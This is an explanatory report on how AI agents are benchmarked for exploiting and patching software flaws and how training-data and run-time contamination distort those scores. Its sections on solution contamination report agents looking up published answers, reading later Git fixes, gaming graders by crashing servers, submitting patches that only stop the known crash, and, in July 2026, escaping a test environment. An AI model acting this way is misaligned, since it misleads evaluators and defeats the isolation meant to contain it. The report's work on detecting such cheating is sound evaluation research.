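Taking control of a program requires much more than triggering a crash. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do it. According to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), the CyberGym team and a group at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy had each been planning such a test. *ExploitGym*'s authors also include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but the academic authors designed the benchmark.

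ExploitGym has 898 tasks: 520 on ordinary programs, 185 on the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and 193 on the Linux kernel. The agent receives the code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent must then run code with privileges it should not have.

To prove it has done so, the agent must capture a flag, a secret string stored where only such code can read it. The test system generates a new flag for each test, so no model can have learned it in training.

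A captured flag shows that the agent broke in, but not how. The software is old and often has other flaws, some easier to exploit than the intended one. Wang and colleagues note that agents may already know about some of these flaws, so they added a judge, another AI agent that reads the full record of the run and the files it produced. The run counts as a success only if the judge finds that the agent used the intended flaw and did not simply reproduce a known public exploit.

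| Model | Flags captured | Successes | Share of flags that counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 78% |

The judge's decisions change the comparison between the two leaders, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that some sceptics about Mythos point out that GPT-5.5 matches it on a range of cyber benchmarks. On ExploitGym, the two are only 16 apart in flags but 37 apart in successes. Mythos Preview also received an adjusted prompt, so neither comparison is exact.

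The right number to use depends on the question. If a company wants to know whether an agent could break into its systems, the number of flags is more relevant because any flaw will do. In most of the runs that failed the second check, the agent had found a more useful flaw near the intended one. In a few, it judged the intended flaw unusable and looked for others, which is arguably more impressive than the assigned task. The number of successes is better for comparing models on the same problem or judging how dangerous a particular flaw is.

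Wang and colleagues checked the AI judge's decisions against those of experts. Two of the researchers independently labelled 59 runs that had captured the flag, then settled their disagreements. They excluded one run that neither could classify, which left 30 that used the intended flaw and 28 that did not. A judge using GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on all 58. A judge using Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56, and in both errors it gave credit for an unrelated flaw.

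This is strong agreement, though a perfect record on 58 runs is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 5%. Across 313 runs, the two judges agreed 94% of the time, and people decided the cases where they disagreed. But only the Claude judge scored the runs of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. If that judge wrongly credited unrelated flaws at the same rate as in the expert check, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be mistakes, too few to change its lead.

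The experts labelled only whether the exploit triggered the intended flaw, so their labels don't show whether the judges can recognise a known exploit. A judge might notice an agent downloading an exploit, but an agent that memorised one in training can reproduce it as if it were new. Wang and colleagues have a partial defence, since complete exploits for most of these flaws are not widely available.

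The headline results also depend on which protections are active. Wang and colleagues switched off the models' safeguards and the target software's standard defences. When they reran the successful tasks with the software defences on, Mythos Preview's number of successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. Newer models have since done better. Anthropic reported in its safety document for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on ExploitGym.

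### Patches that only stop the crash

A patch is harder to check than an exploit because it has to block every way of triggering the flaw and leave the rest of the program working, whereas an exploit only has to work once. Many benchmarks nevertheless run one known proof of concept and pass the patch if the program no longer crashes.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler translates a program into simple instructions, and its interpreter carries them out. The compiler sometimes packed a function's inputs incorrectly, which caused a crash when the interpreter tried to read them. The developers fixed the compiler, while an AI agent added a check where the crash occurred. The agent's check stopped the known proof of concept from working, but similar inputs could still cause a crash elsewhere, and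 some harmless programs would silently produce wrong results.

To catch such patches, Shen and colleagues generated many variations of each proof of concept. They also compared the program's output on harmless inputs with that of a correctly patched version, then ran the project's own tests. They gave 213 tasks to 11 agents. Codex CLI with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the original crash in 97.2% of tasks and passed all the checks in 59.2%. On average, checking only for the original crash inflated the agents' scores by a factor of 1.83.

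That figure probably overstates the problem for an ordinary set of flaws, because Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause lay outside the chain of functions running at the time of the crash, where a superficial fix is most tempting. They also found that about 25% of agents' patches on an older benchmark closely resembled the developers' own. The agents may have remembered some of these patches, but many security patches are only a few lines long, and two competent programmers could write the same one.

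Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, reached a similar result with a different check. They collected 112 flaws from 84 projects, choosing flaws for which the developers had added new tests along with the fix. Each AI patch had to compile, stop the crash in ten runs, and pass both the project's existing tests and the new ones.

| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the existing tests | Passed the developers' new tests |
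|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the crash, 32.7% failed the developers' new tests, and the existing tests caught few of these. This casts some doubt on BountyBench's 90% patch scores, which rest on one exploit per flaw and on health tests written by people. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a patch could pass both and still be incomplete or break something else. The patches would have to be graded again to find out how many did.

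A patch can fail the new tests and still be safe. In one of Le and colleagues' examples, a function in the programming language PHP crashed when it treated a value of another type as text. The developers corrected the way it identified types. An alternative patch made the function reject any mixture of text and other values. This also stopped the crash, but it broke calls that mix numbers and text, which PHP is supposed to allow. Le and colleagues call a patch that stops the crash but breaks a feature "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance. That is too strong for the PHP patch, which many administrators would accept for a few days rather than leave the vulnerability open.

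Graders can also fail correct patches. In one case, an agent correctly fixed a flaw in the web framework Fiber and added its own test. The developers' new test changed the same file, so the grading script could not insert the developers' test and recorded a failure. Such conflicts affected up to about 32% of cases in one full run. Le and colleagues solved the problem by restoring the original test files before grading.

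Small changes to the prompt can affect scores as much as a new model does. When Le and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 how to build and test each project, the share of C and C++ crashes it stopped rose from 72% to 92%, but the share of patches that passed the developers' new tests rose only from 28% to 36%. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, advises buyers of AI repair tools to ask what the prompt contained and how the vendor counted timeouts and grading errors.

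CWE-bench, released in November 2026, addresses several of these problems. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues put new vulnerabilities into real software and tell the agent only what the system does and what threats it faces. The agent must find and repair the flaws. A patch passes if it blocks the researchers' exploits and the software still works.

The team used panels of AI judges to look for errors in the graders, and reviewed by hand the runs where a panel and a grader disagreed. They then added tests to catch incomplete repairs and removed tests that only one particular solution could pass. They made sure that each grader rejects the project's published patch for the older, real flaw, so an agent can't pass by reproducing it from memory. Graders may test only behaviour that an agent could infer from its instructions, a safeguard that developers' own tests lack. The best agent, Claude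 Code with Claude Opus 5.5, passed 67.1% of the 250 tasks on an average attempt, and 79.2% at least once in four attempts.

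## How a published answer reaches the agent, in training or during the test

CWE-bench's graders reject a project's published patch because an agent may remember it from training. An agent may also come across a published answer during the test. Both risks depend on how widely the answer has spread. Even for CVE-2023-46219, a minor curl flaw in BountyBench, the explanation or patch appears in at least ten public places.

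### The public copies of one flaw

The curl project published the original fix and advisory. Stenberg (2023), in *fopen*, removed the flaw by changing how curl names its temporary files, adding 60 lines and deleting 5 in a single file. The advisory on curl's website explains that curl used to make the temporary name by adding an ending to the user's own file name, which could exceed the system's length limit if that name was already close to it.

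Other organisations then copied these documents, and some of the copies contain more than the originals. The security project Openwall archives curl's *HSTS long file name clears contents* (2023), the advisory as emailed to curl's mailing lists. OSV's *CURL-CVE-2023-46219* (2023) adds the name of the function that changed. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer-incident response centre, republishes the CVE record with links to the HackerOne report and curl's page.

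The message on Stenberg's patch doesn't mention security, but the Linux distribution openSUSE keeps a copy of the patch in a file named after the CVE identifier. A model could learn from that copy that the patch fixes CVE-2023-46219.

New copies of vulnerability descriptions keep appearing. JuliaLang's *JLSEC-2026-1343*, an advisory for users of the Julia programming language, repeats the 2023 CVE description word for word. Training data limited to pages from 2026 could therefore still include a description of this flaw.

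The flaw also appears in collections made for AI work, including the BountyBench files that Zhang and colleagues released. HackerOne has published 12,618 disclosed reports as a dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and has split them into training, validation and test sets. The dataset probably includes the curl report, since HackerOne says it contains all disclosed reports.

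### What developers have documented about training

None of this proves that a particular model was trained on any of these pages. Most developers don't list their training documents, so for the leading general-purpose models we can only infer exposure because the pages were public and widely copied. The evidence is firmer for two families of security models whose makers described their data.

Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B is a small language model for security work. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*, Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025) describe training an existing model, Llama 3.1-8B, further on security text. Their crawler started from a list of security websites and followed links as long as the pages stayed relevant. It gathered more than 4 tebibytes of raw data, which they cut to about 5 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

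When they tried some common filters for low-quality text on a sample of their crawl, the filters removed pages from some of the sources they most wanted, including the CVE database, so they dropped most of the filters.

Kassianik and colleagues also found a reason to doubt that every model was trained on the CVE records. FineWeb, a large public collection of web text for training, keeps only pages that a program identifies as English with enough confidence. The researchers say this filter would exclude many CVE descriptions because they are so full of code and abbreviations. A general-purpose model may therefore have been trained on fewer CVE records than their number online suggests. The filter offers less protection against contamination for the curl flaw, because its advisory is in ordinary sentences and its patch is in a code repository, which developers can collect separately.

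The further training helped most on CTIBench-RCM, a test where a model reads the description of a vulnerability and names its CWE class. Foundation-Sec-8B scored 72.0%, against 63.0% for the model it started from. Its scores on two other security tests stayed level or fell slightly. Public CVE records often list the CWE class, so the answers to CTIBench-RCM are in the kind of database that the crawler had visited. The scores can't show whether the model learned to classify flaws better or remembered some of the records.

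Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *MiST* that security benchmarks often take their examples from the same public records that developers use for training. Their training material started with records from the US National Vulnerability Database, including advisory text, CWE classes and, for some flaws, the vulnerable or patched code. Another model then rewrote each document in several forms, such as paraphrases, textbook chapters, and questions with answers.

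Before the rewriting, Ovadia and colleagues removed the CVE records used in two parts of CTIBench. They also removed code whose fix appears in the held-out parts of PrimeVul, a benchmark that pairs vulnerable functions with repaired ones. The order mattered because a filter that looks for matching words, which they also used, can easily miss a record once a model has paraphrased it. They acknowledge that some paraphrased test material may remain.

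Vulnerability records can also enter training as questions with known answers. In a later experiment, Ovadia and colleagues rewarded their model for giving the correct CWE class or severity rating for a CVE. Repeated practice on these records could improve a model's judgement of new flaws as well as its memory of old ones.

Copies of the test questions themselves seem to be rarer. For *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) searched public collections of example conversations that developers use to turn a raw model into an assistant. Two widely used collections, Tülu 3 and Alpaca, contained no exact copies of questions from four security tests. But a third, Primus-Reasoning, contained 83.1% of the questions in two parts of CTIBench, because its makers had built it from CTIBench tasks.

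A looser search for similar meaning flagged 28% of another test, CyberMetric, as present in Tülu 3, but an AI judge that checked the matches confirmed only 0.6%. Such a search can match unrelated security texts because they share so much vocabulary. The study is good evidence that these general collections contain few copied test questions. It doesn't measure source contamination, because it compared the training data with the questions and not with the advisories behind them.

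BountyBench's logs, however, provide a little evidence that naming the right CVE was usually not enough for the 2025 models it tested to exploit the flaw. Zhang and colleagues found 192 discovery runs in which an agent mentioned at least one CVE identifier. In 49 of them, the agent named the right one. Some of those agents had read it in their instructions, because the title of the curl report includes it, and others may have found it in the project's files. Only three of the 49 runs succeeded, all on the curl flaw, where the instructions gave the identifier.

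### HackerOne's promise not to train on reports

Reports that are still private have more protection. In 2026, HackerOne launched a service that uses AI agents and human experts to test customers' systems, and researchers asked whether the company had trained the agents on their bounty submissions. According to SC Media's *HackerOne clarifies AI training stance amid researcher concerns*, chief executive Kara Sprague replied that HackerOne does not train generative AI on researchers' submissions or customers' confidential data, either itself or through others. Two rival platforms, Intigriti and Bugcrowd, gave similar assurances.

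The company's written policy is slightly narrower. In *Responsible AI at HackerOne*, Singh and Prins (2026) promise not to train or improve generative models on "confidential customer or researcher data". The policy also bars the two suppliers that run models for HackerOne, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, from keeping what HackerOne sends them or training on it.

A report is no longer confidential after HackerOne publishes it, so the written policy appears to allow training on disclosed reports. Sprague's statement, as SC Media reports it, covers all submissions and would rule that out. The difference hardly matters for contamination, because neither the policy nor the statement stops other developers from collecting public reports from the website or downloading the dataset that HackerOne itself divided up for machine learning. The restriction on Anthropic covers only the data that HackerOne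 sends it, not pages that Anthropic collects from the open web.

HackerOne also does not control the patch, which belongs to the software project. For the curl flaw, the policy would have protected the report during the five weeks between Arciemowicz's submission and its publication, but not the patch, which was public for the last two weeks of that period. The policy is much more useful for reports that HackerOne never discloses. Outsiders would need permission to build a test from those reports, but the test would start with material that is probably not in any training set.

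### Five types of contamination

Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five types according to what would prevent it. Their "derivative" type is the same as source contamination in earlier sections, and their "acquired" type is run-time leakage. The table shows how all five apply to tests of security ability.

| Type | What reaches the model | Example with the curl flaw | What would prevent it |
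|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, in any wording | The training data include BountyBench's curl task | Keeping the test private |
| Derivative | The documents behind the item | The training data include the advisory or the patch | Using source documents that were not in the training data |
| Temporal | An outcome that nobody knew when the item was written | An evaluator asks for unknown flaws in curl in October 2023, then tests a model trained in 2024 | Asking about things still unknown at the model's cutoff |
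| Distributional | The general pattern of such items | The model has seen so many file-name bugs that it guesses the answer without analysing the code | Changing surface details and comparing the scores |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test | The agent opens curl's advisory | Isolating the test and reading the logs |

Angulo and colleagues separate direct from derivative contamination by asking whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. By this test, a translated copy of a BountyBench task is direct contamination, and the original advisory is derivative. The distinction is less clear in security than in most fields, because an Exploit task includes the researcher's whole report, so a model could have read most of the task before it became part of a benchmark.

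Temporal contamination is uncommon in vulnerability tests because evaluators normally write a task after the flaw is public. It would be a serious problem for a test of foresight, such as one that asks which of this month's new flaws criminals will use. A model trained a year later might already know the answer, even if none of the documents the evaluator used contained it.

The distributional type is the hardest to apply to security. Angulo and colleagues give the example of models that score well on new arithmetic word problems but often fail when someone changes the names and numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. An evaluator could similarly rename a program's functions and add harmless code, then compare the agent's scores on the two versions. A drop larger than chance would explain would suggest the agent had relied on superficial features.

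If the score holds up, though, knowing the pattern looks more like a tester's expertise. Angulo and colleagues set no fixed threshold for this type because the answer depends on what ability the evaluator claims to measure.

### Why a private test is still exposed

Many evaluators keep their tests private to stop them from leaking, but according to Angulo and colleagues, this prevents only direct contamination, one of the five types. For example, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses a non-public version of CVE-Bench and has added private tasks of its own. In CVE-Bench, agents exploit known CVEs on a test server. Developers can't train on the tasks CAISI added, but if those tasks follow the benchmark's format, each concerns a flaw with a public record.

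How much privacy helps depends on the job the agent has to do:

- **Finding:** Privacy helps least, because the advisory gives away where the flaw is, and that is most of the answer.
- **Exploiting:** Privacy can help a good deal if the evaluator gives every agent the report. The remaining secret is then the working exploit, which the evaluator may have had to write.
- **Patching:** Privacy fails if the project has published its own patch. Had Zhang and colleagues kept BountyBench private, only the patches they wrote themselves would have stayed out of everyone's training data.

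Keeping a test private can even make source contamination worse. Ovadia and colleagues could see which CVE records CTIBench used, so they could remove them. A careful developer can't do this for a secret test. The evaluator could send the developer a list of CVE identifiers to exclude, but the list would reveal what the test contains.

An evaluator could keep the reports out of the model's training data by choosing flaws disclosed after training ended. But an agent with web access can still read those reports during the test.

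### How agents find answers during a test

The curl run is one of very few known cases in BountyBench of an agent looking online for a published answer. Claude Code had a tool for reading web pages, and Zhang and colleagues found three uses of it, all in discovery tasks where the agent was given the flaw's CWE class and the report's title. One was the visit to curl's advisory. The other two came in a single run on FastAPI, a toolkit for building web services. The agent searched the project's reported issues and then its security advisories, but neither helped, and the run failed.

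The difference was probably that the curl report's title included a CVE identifier. The address of curl's page is little more than the site's name and that identifier, so the agent could go straight to the answer, whereas in the FastAPI run it had to search. Evaluators who leave a CVE identifier in the instructions therefore give an agent with web access something close to a link to the answer.

The agent was not breaking any rule, either. Its instructions said that it had full access to the machine and could download files.

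CAISI calls this problem solution contamination. It occurs when an agent solves a task with information that the evaluator did not intend to provide and that would not be available in the real situation the test imitates. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, summarise what CAISI found when it reviewed the logs of its old tests in 2025.

Some agents looked up answers to Cybench's hacking puzzles online, where competitors often publish walkthroughs after a competition. In the logs that CAISI examined, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a task this way three times and its older model o3 once. CAISI found no successful case among the other models it checked, which included several from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

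Sometimes the answer is already inside the test environment, where network restrictions cannot keep an agent from finding it. CAISI accidentally left the solution to one Cybench task in a configuration file, and agents found it there.

The best-known case of this kind involves SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair real bugs in open-source software. Programmers usually keep such software in Git, which stores every past change. To recreate a bug, an evaluator sets the code back to the version before the fix. But if the evaluator copied the whole repository, the later changes are still in it, and an agent can read them with an ordinary Git command. Users reported that agents had done so. In CAISI's logs, Claude Opus 4 looked at some later changes but never at the official fix for the bug it was working on.

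CAISI found two cases in which o3 obtained newer code from outside. Agents had internet access so that they could install the software they needed, but the model could also use it to read the current code on GitHub, or to install the latest release and see how the developers had fixed the bug. A vulnerability benchmark has the same weakness, because the newest version of the software normally includes the patch.

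Hamin and Edelman report that solution contamination produced a successful answer in only 0.3% of Cybench logs and 0.1% of SWE-bench Verified logs. Both figures are minimums, since CAISI's search could miss cases. Attempts to solve tasks in unintended ways were much more common than successes.

A rate of 0.3% would barely change an average score, but it can matter a lot on hard tasks. The best agent on BountyBench's discovery tasks found only five flaws, so one leaked answer would have made up a fifth of its score. The figures also come from models that are less capable than newer ones, and on Cybench the only two models that succeeded were among the most capable CAISI tested. Angulo and colleagues likewise expect the problem to grow as agents improve. They acknowledge that the evidence is lopsided, because only agents leave a record of where they looked.

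CAISI separately counted a different kind of cheating, which it calls grader gaming. In 4.8% of logs on its version of CVE-Bench, the agent succeeded by overwhelming the server until it crashed, without using the intended flaw. The agent hadn't learned the answer from anywhere, so cutting off the internet would not have helped. The remedy is a better check of which flaw the agent used, such as the one in ExploitGym.

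### Preventing run-time leakage

The most direct control is to run the test without access to the open web, which means installing everything the agent needs beforehand. Blocking web pages isn't enough if the agent can still download software packages, as the o3 cases showed. Evaluators who must allow package downloads could limit them to versions released before the fix.

The second control is to remove later changes from the agent's copy of the code. BountyBench includes each project's history only up to the vulnerable version, so agents can study how the code developed without seeing the fix. This is realistic, because a maintainer looking for a flaw would have that history too. The evaluator also has to check for solution files, as CAISI learned from its configuration file. According to Angulo and colleagues, a 2026 study by Gupta and colleagues found that agents scored lower without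 access to later changes. Earlier tests therefore probably counted some copying as skill.

Evaluators also need to read the logs, which can reveal a route that nobody thought to close. CAISI had too many logs for people to read, so it used language models to search them. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that it gave each model a list of the known ways to cheat on the benchmark being reviewed, with examples of what to count and what to ignore, and a category for anything else. People then checked every successful case before CAISI reported it. This should keep false accusations low, but it can't recover cases the models missed.

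Hamin and Edelman also advise evaluators to put clear rules in the agent's instructions. Angulo and colleagues do not count such rules as a control, because the test would then depend on the tested system obeying them. A rule against looking up the flaw is still useful, since it makes clear which runs to disqualify and may prevent some lookups. But it doesn't show that an agent complied, so an evaluator still needs the isolation and the logs.

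Isolation can also fail, as it did in July 2026, when models escaped their test environment during a cyber benchmark. Angulo and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the environment's boundary separately, because the agent's own log is poor evidence after a breach.

All these controls apply to a particular run. Benchmark creators can remove later changes from the code they distribute, but they can't know whether someone else will run the benchmark with internet access. Angulo and colleagues have therefore designed a form on which they want evaluators to disclose the controls with each score. But even a complete and accurate log wouldn't reveal that an agent had remembered an answer from training. If Claude Code had remembered curl's advisory this way, it could have gone directly to the right function without opening a web page, and the log would have looked like a record of skilled work.

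## Comparing scores before and after a model's knowledge cutoff

A model's scores might show what it remembered from training, which a log cannot. If a model learned the answers to old flaws in training, it should do better on those flaws than on ones that became public after its training data ended. Comparing the two scores is the most common check for contamination in this field, largely because the evaluator doesn't need to see the training data and has usually run all the tests already.

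### How the check works

The evaluator takes five steps:

1. Date each flaw by the first day on which anything useful about it became public. That may be the day of the patch and not of the advisory.
2. Find the knowledge cutoff of the exact model version under test, preferably in the developer's own documents.
3. Sort the flaws into pre-cutoff and post-cutoff groups.
4. Compare the success rates, using the same agent, tools and limits for both groups and no web access. An agent that can look up answers might do as well on new flaws as on remembered ones.
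5. Calculate an interval for the difference, which is the range of true differences that fit the results reasonably well.

Evaluators often replace the last step with a significance test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed. If chance would do so fairly often, they report no significant difference. But they can easily miss a real difference when the test has few items, so the interval is more informative.

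### CyberGym's results

CyberGym contains enough vulnerabilities to make the date comparison worth trying, and they became public between January 2017 and 21 April 2025. Wang and colleagues tested eleven models on the benchmark and ran the comparison for four, each with more than 50 vulnerabilities that became public after its cutoff. They used the benchmark's main task, in which the agent gets a description of the vulnerability. The intervals in this table are based on the published counts, and a negative drop means the model did better on the later vulnerabilities.

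| Model | Cutoff | Success before | Success after | Drop in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 October 2024 | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) | −0.6 (−9.2 to 5.1) |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 June 2024 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) | 4.1 (−1.2 to 7.3) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 30 September 2024 | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) | −0.2 (−6.8 to 3.8) |
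| o4-mini | 1 June 2024 | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) | −0.4 (−4.7 to 1.6) |

Three of the four models scored slightly higher on flaws from after their cutoff, whereas memorization would raise scores on earlier flaws. Only GPT-4.1 scored lower, and two significance tests gave p-values of 0.13 and 0.11 for its drop, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight or nine. Wang and colleagues concluded that contamination had a limited impact.

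GPT-4.1's drop looked more prominent in the first version of the paper, where Wang and colleagues compared only two models. Their figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the later flaws was also slightly different in that version, at 12.1%.

### The GPT-4.1 drop, worked through

GPT-4.1 reproduced 8 of the 142 later flaws. At its rate on the earlier flaws, it would have reproduced about 14, so the apparent effect is a difference of about six flaws.

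The usual formula for the interval uses the two success rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the number of flaws in each group, *n*₁ and *n*₂:

$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

For GPT-4.1, the first term under the root is 0.000064 and the second is 0.000374. The drop is therefore 4.1 points plus or minus 4.1, or between 0.0 and 8.2 points. About 85% of the uncertainty comes from the second term, which depends on the 142 later flaws, so adding another thousand old flaws would barely narrow the interval.

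This formula is rough when one group has only eight successes. The table uses Newcombe's method, which is more accurate for small counts and gives a range from a 1.2-point rise to a 7.3-point drop. By either method, the data are consistent with both no effect and a drop of seven or eight points. A drop that large would mean that most of GPT-4.1's 9.7% score on older flaws came from having seen them.

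Other CyberGym results make so large an effect less likely. Remembering a report should help most when the agent gets no description of the flaw. Without one, GPT-4.1 triggered 5 of the 142 flaws from after its cutoff, and this 3.5% rate matches its rate on the whole benchmark. With only five successes, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5% to 8%. o4-mini, which has the same cutoff, showed no drop on the same 142 flaws, but it solved only four of them.

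Testing several models also makes it more likely that one will show a gap by chance. If the four comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.13 or lower would be about 43%. They are not fully independent, because the models were tested on mostly the same flaws, but GPT-4.1's drop is still weaker evidence than if Wang and colleagues had tested only that model.

### How many flaws a clear answer needs

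Suppose a model truly solves 50% of the flaws it might have seen and 40% of those it could not have seen. That is a large enough effect to change how people read its score. An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting it, at the usual 5% significance threshold, needs this many flaws in each group:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2 \times 0.45 \times 0.55} + 0.84\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.6}\right)^2}{(0.5 - 0.4)^2} \approx 388$$

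The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold, the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, and the 0.45 is the average of the two rates. Because the gap is squared, halving it to five points roughly quadruples the number of flaws per group, to about 1,565.

CyberGym has plenty of flaws from before GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff but only 142 from after it. With that few, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the model's success rate only if the rate fell by about two thirds, from 9.7% to roughly 3.3%. Detecting the drop that Wang and colleagues observed would take about 460 flaws from after the cutoff.

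BountyBench is too small for this check. Zhang and colleagues chose recent flaws, and 34 of the 40 became public in 2024 or 2025, but a flaw from March 2024 would still predate the cutoffs of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two of the models they tested. Even if a cutoff divided the 40 flaws evenly, the 95% confidence interval for a model that solved about half of each group would extend 31 points either side of the observed gap. The gap would be even less reliable if measured in award money.

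A success on a post-cutoff flaw is useful evidence even when the before-and-after comparison is uninformative. If the dates are right and the agent had no web access, the model succeeded without having read the answer. GPT-4.1's five successes without a description are therefore reasonable evidence that it could sometimes find flaws it had never read about, but they don't show how much of its score on the other 1,365 flaws came from memory.

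### Groups that differ in more than date

The comparison works only if the two groups of flaws would be equally hard for a model that had seen neither. Wang and colleagues checked this using the length of the input known to trigger each flaw, because long inputs are much harder for agents to construct. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 43.5% of flaws with a known input shorter than 10 bytes, but on only 2.7% of those with an input of 100,000 bytes or more. The mix of lengths was similar before and after each cutoff, so input length probably didn't create or hide a gap in scores.

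Wang and colleagues collected nearly all of the 142 flaws from after GPT-4.1's cutoff themselves, while the older flaws come from the ARVO dataset. They applied the same quality filters to both groups, but any remaining difference in how the groups were prepared would look like an effect of the cutoff.

The problem is much more serious in *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission in order to find weaknesses. The benchmark has twelve vulnerable websites and similar systems, with 208 public CVEs and 83 flaws that are undisclosed or have no CVE identifier. *PentestEval* compares nine models on each stage of an attack. For every model, it puts all 83 of those flaws in the post-cutoff group, along with any CVEs from after the model's cutoff.

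The table shows two of the stages. In the first, the model plans searches for weaknesses that might affect the target. Its score is the overlap between the resulting list and one made by experts, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). In the second, the model receives the details of a weakness and writes an exploit, and its score is the share of exploits that work. Each cell gives the pre-cutoff score first, then the score for the later or undisclosed group.

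| Model | Flaws in each group | Gathering weaknesses | Writing a working exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72 / 219 | 0.32 / 0.20 | 0.00 / 0.29 |
| GPT-4o mini | 155 / 136 | 0.44 / 0.14 | 0.06 / 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 155 / 136 | 0.51 / 0.21 | 0.06 / 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 179 / 112 | 0.12 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.43 |
| Qwen-Plus | 197 / 94 | 0.41 / 0.23 | 0.13 / 0.71 |
| Qwen-Max | 179 / 112 | 0.39 / 0.19 | 0.00 / 0.71 |
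| DeepSeek-V3 | 183 / 108 | 0.43 / 0.33 | 0.13 / 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 183 / 108 | 0.16 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.43 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 195 / 96 | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.00 / 0.75 |

Yang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for pre-cutoff CVEs across the stages and inferred that exposure had a limited effect. But all nine models did better on pre-cutoff CVEs in the gathering stage, and all nine wrote working exploits more often for post-cutoff CVEs.

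Differences in the kind of flaw probably explain both patterns better than memory does. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's later group contains only 13 CVEs from after its cutoff, and the other 83 flaws have no public CVE record. Some of those may be years old, since a weak password or a bad configuration often has no CVE. In the gathering stage, a program runs the model's searches on the live web, where CVEs are easy to find because official databases list them in a fixed format. Flaws without CVEs tend to appear in scattered blog posts and forum threads, and the models found only 17% of them on average. Many of these flaws may also be simpler to attack, which would explain the exploit scores.

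Yang and colleagues could have made a fairer comparison by leaving out the 83 flaws. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose cutoff was in September 2021, that would leave 72 CVEs before the cutoff and 136 after it. For the newer models, too few CVEs from after their cutoffs would remain.

A change in the mix of flaws can also make the newer group look easier. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) introduces CWE-Trace, a benchmark built from 417 CVEs in the Linux kernel. Each CVE supplies one vulnerable and one patched piece of code. The older group, up to 2024, has 628 pieces of code from 74 CWE classes, and the 2025 group has 206 pieces from 19 classes. In one task, the model ranks the classes that might fit a flaw. GPT-4.1-mini's score for placing the right class near the top rose from 5.79% on the older flaws to 27.55% on the newer ones. Zibaeirad and Vieira attribute much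 of this rise to the smaller number of classes.

The main task was to decide whether a piece of code was vulnerable. Eight models without extra security training averaged 44.3% on the older code and 44.7% on the newer. Six of them scored close to 50%, which a model would get by always giving the same answer. Some models nearly did that. For example, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 called almost everything vulnerable, and GPT-4.1-mini called almost everything safe. A model that does no better than this on old flaws is getting no useful help from memory, so the result is informative about these eight models but is weak evidence about a strong agent that solves many of its tasks.

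Zibaeirad and Vieira also ran a version of the check that doesn't depend on cutoff dates. They trained three of the models further on public vulnerability datasets, so they knew which CVEs each model had seen during that training. After training on one of the datasets, Qwen3-4B improved by 33.2 points on older flaws whose CVE was in the data and by 36.0 points on older flaws whose CVE was not. Most of the improvement came from the model answering where it had previously declined to.

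They then looked at why the overlap hadn't helped. For 84% of the overlapping samples, the training data contained nothing the model could usefully have memorised, often because the vulnerable function itself was missing. A date comparison has the same weakness, since its pre-cutoff group probably includes many flaws whose answers weren't in the training data, which makes any effect of memorisation on the rest harder to detect.

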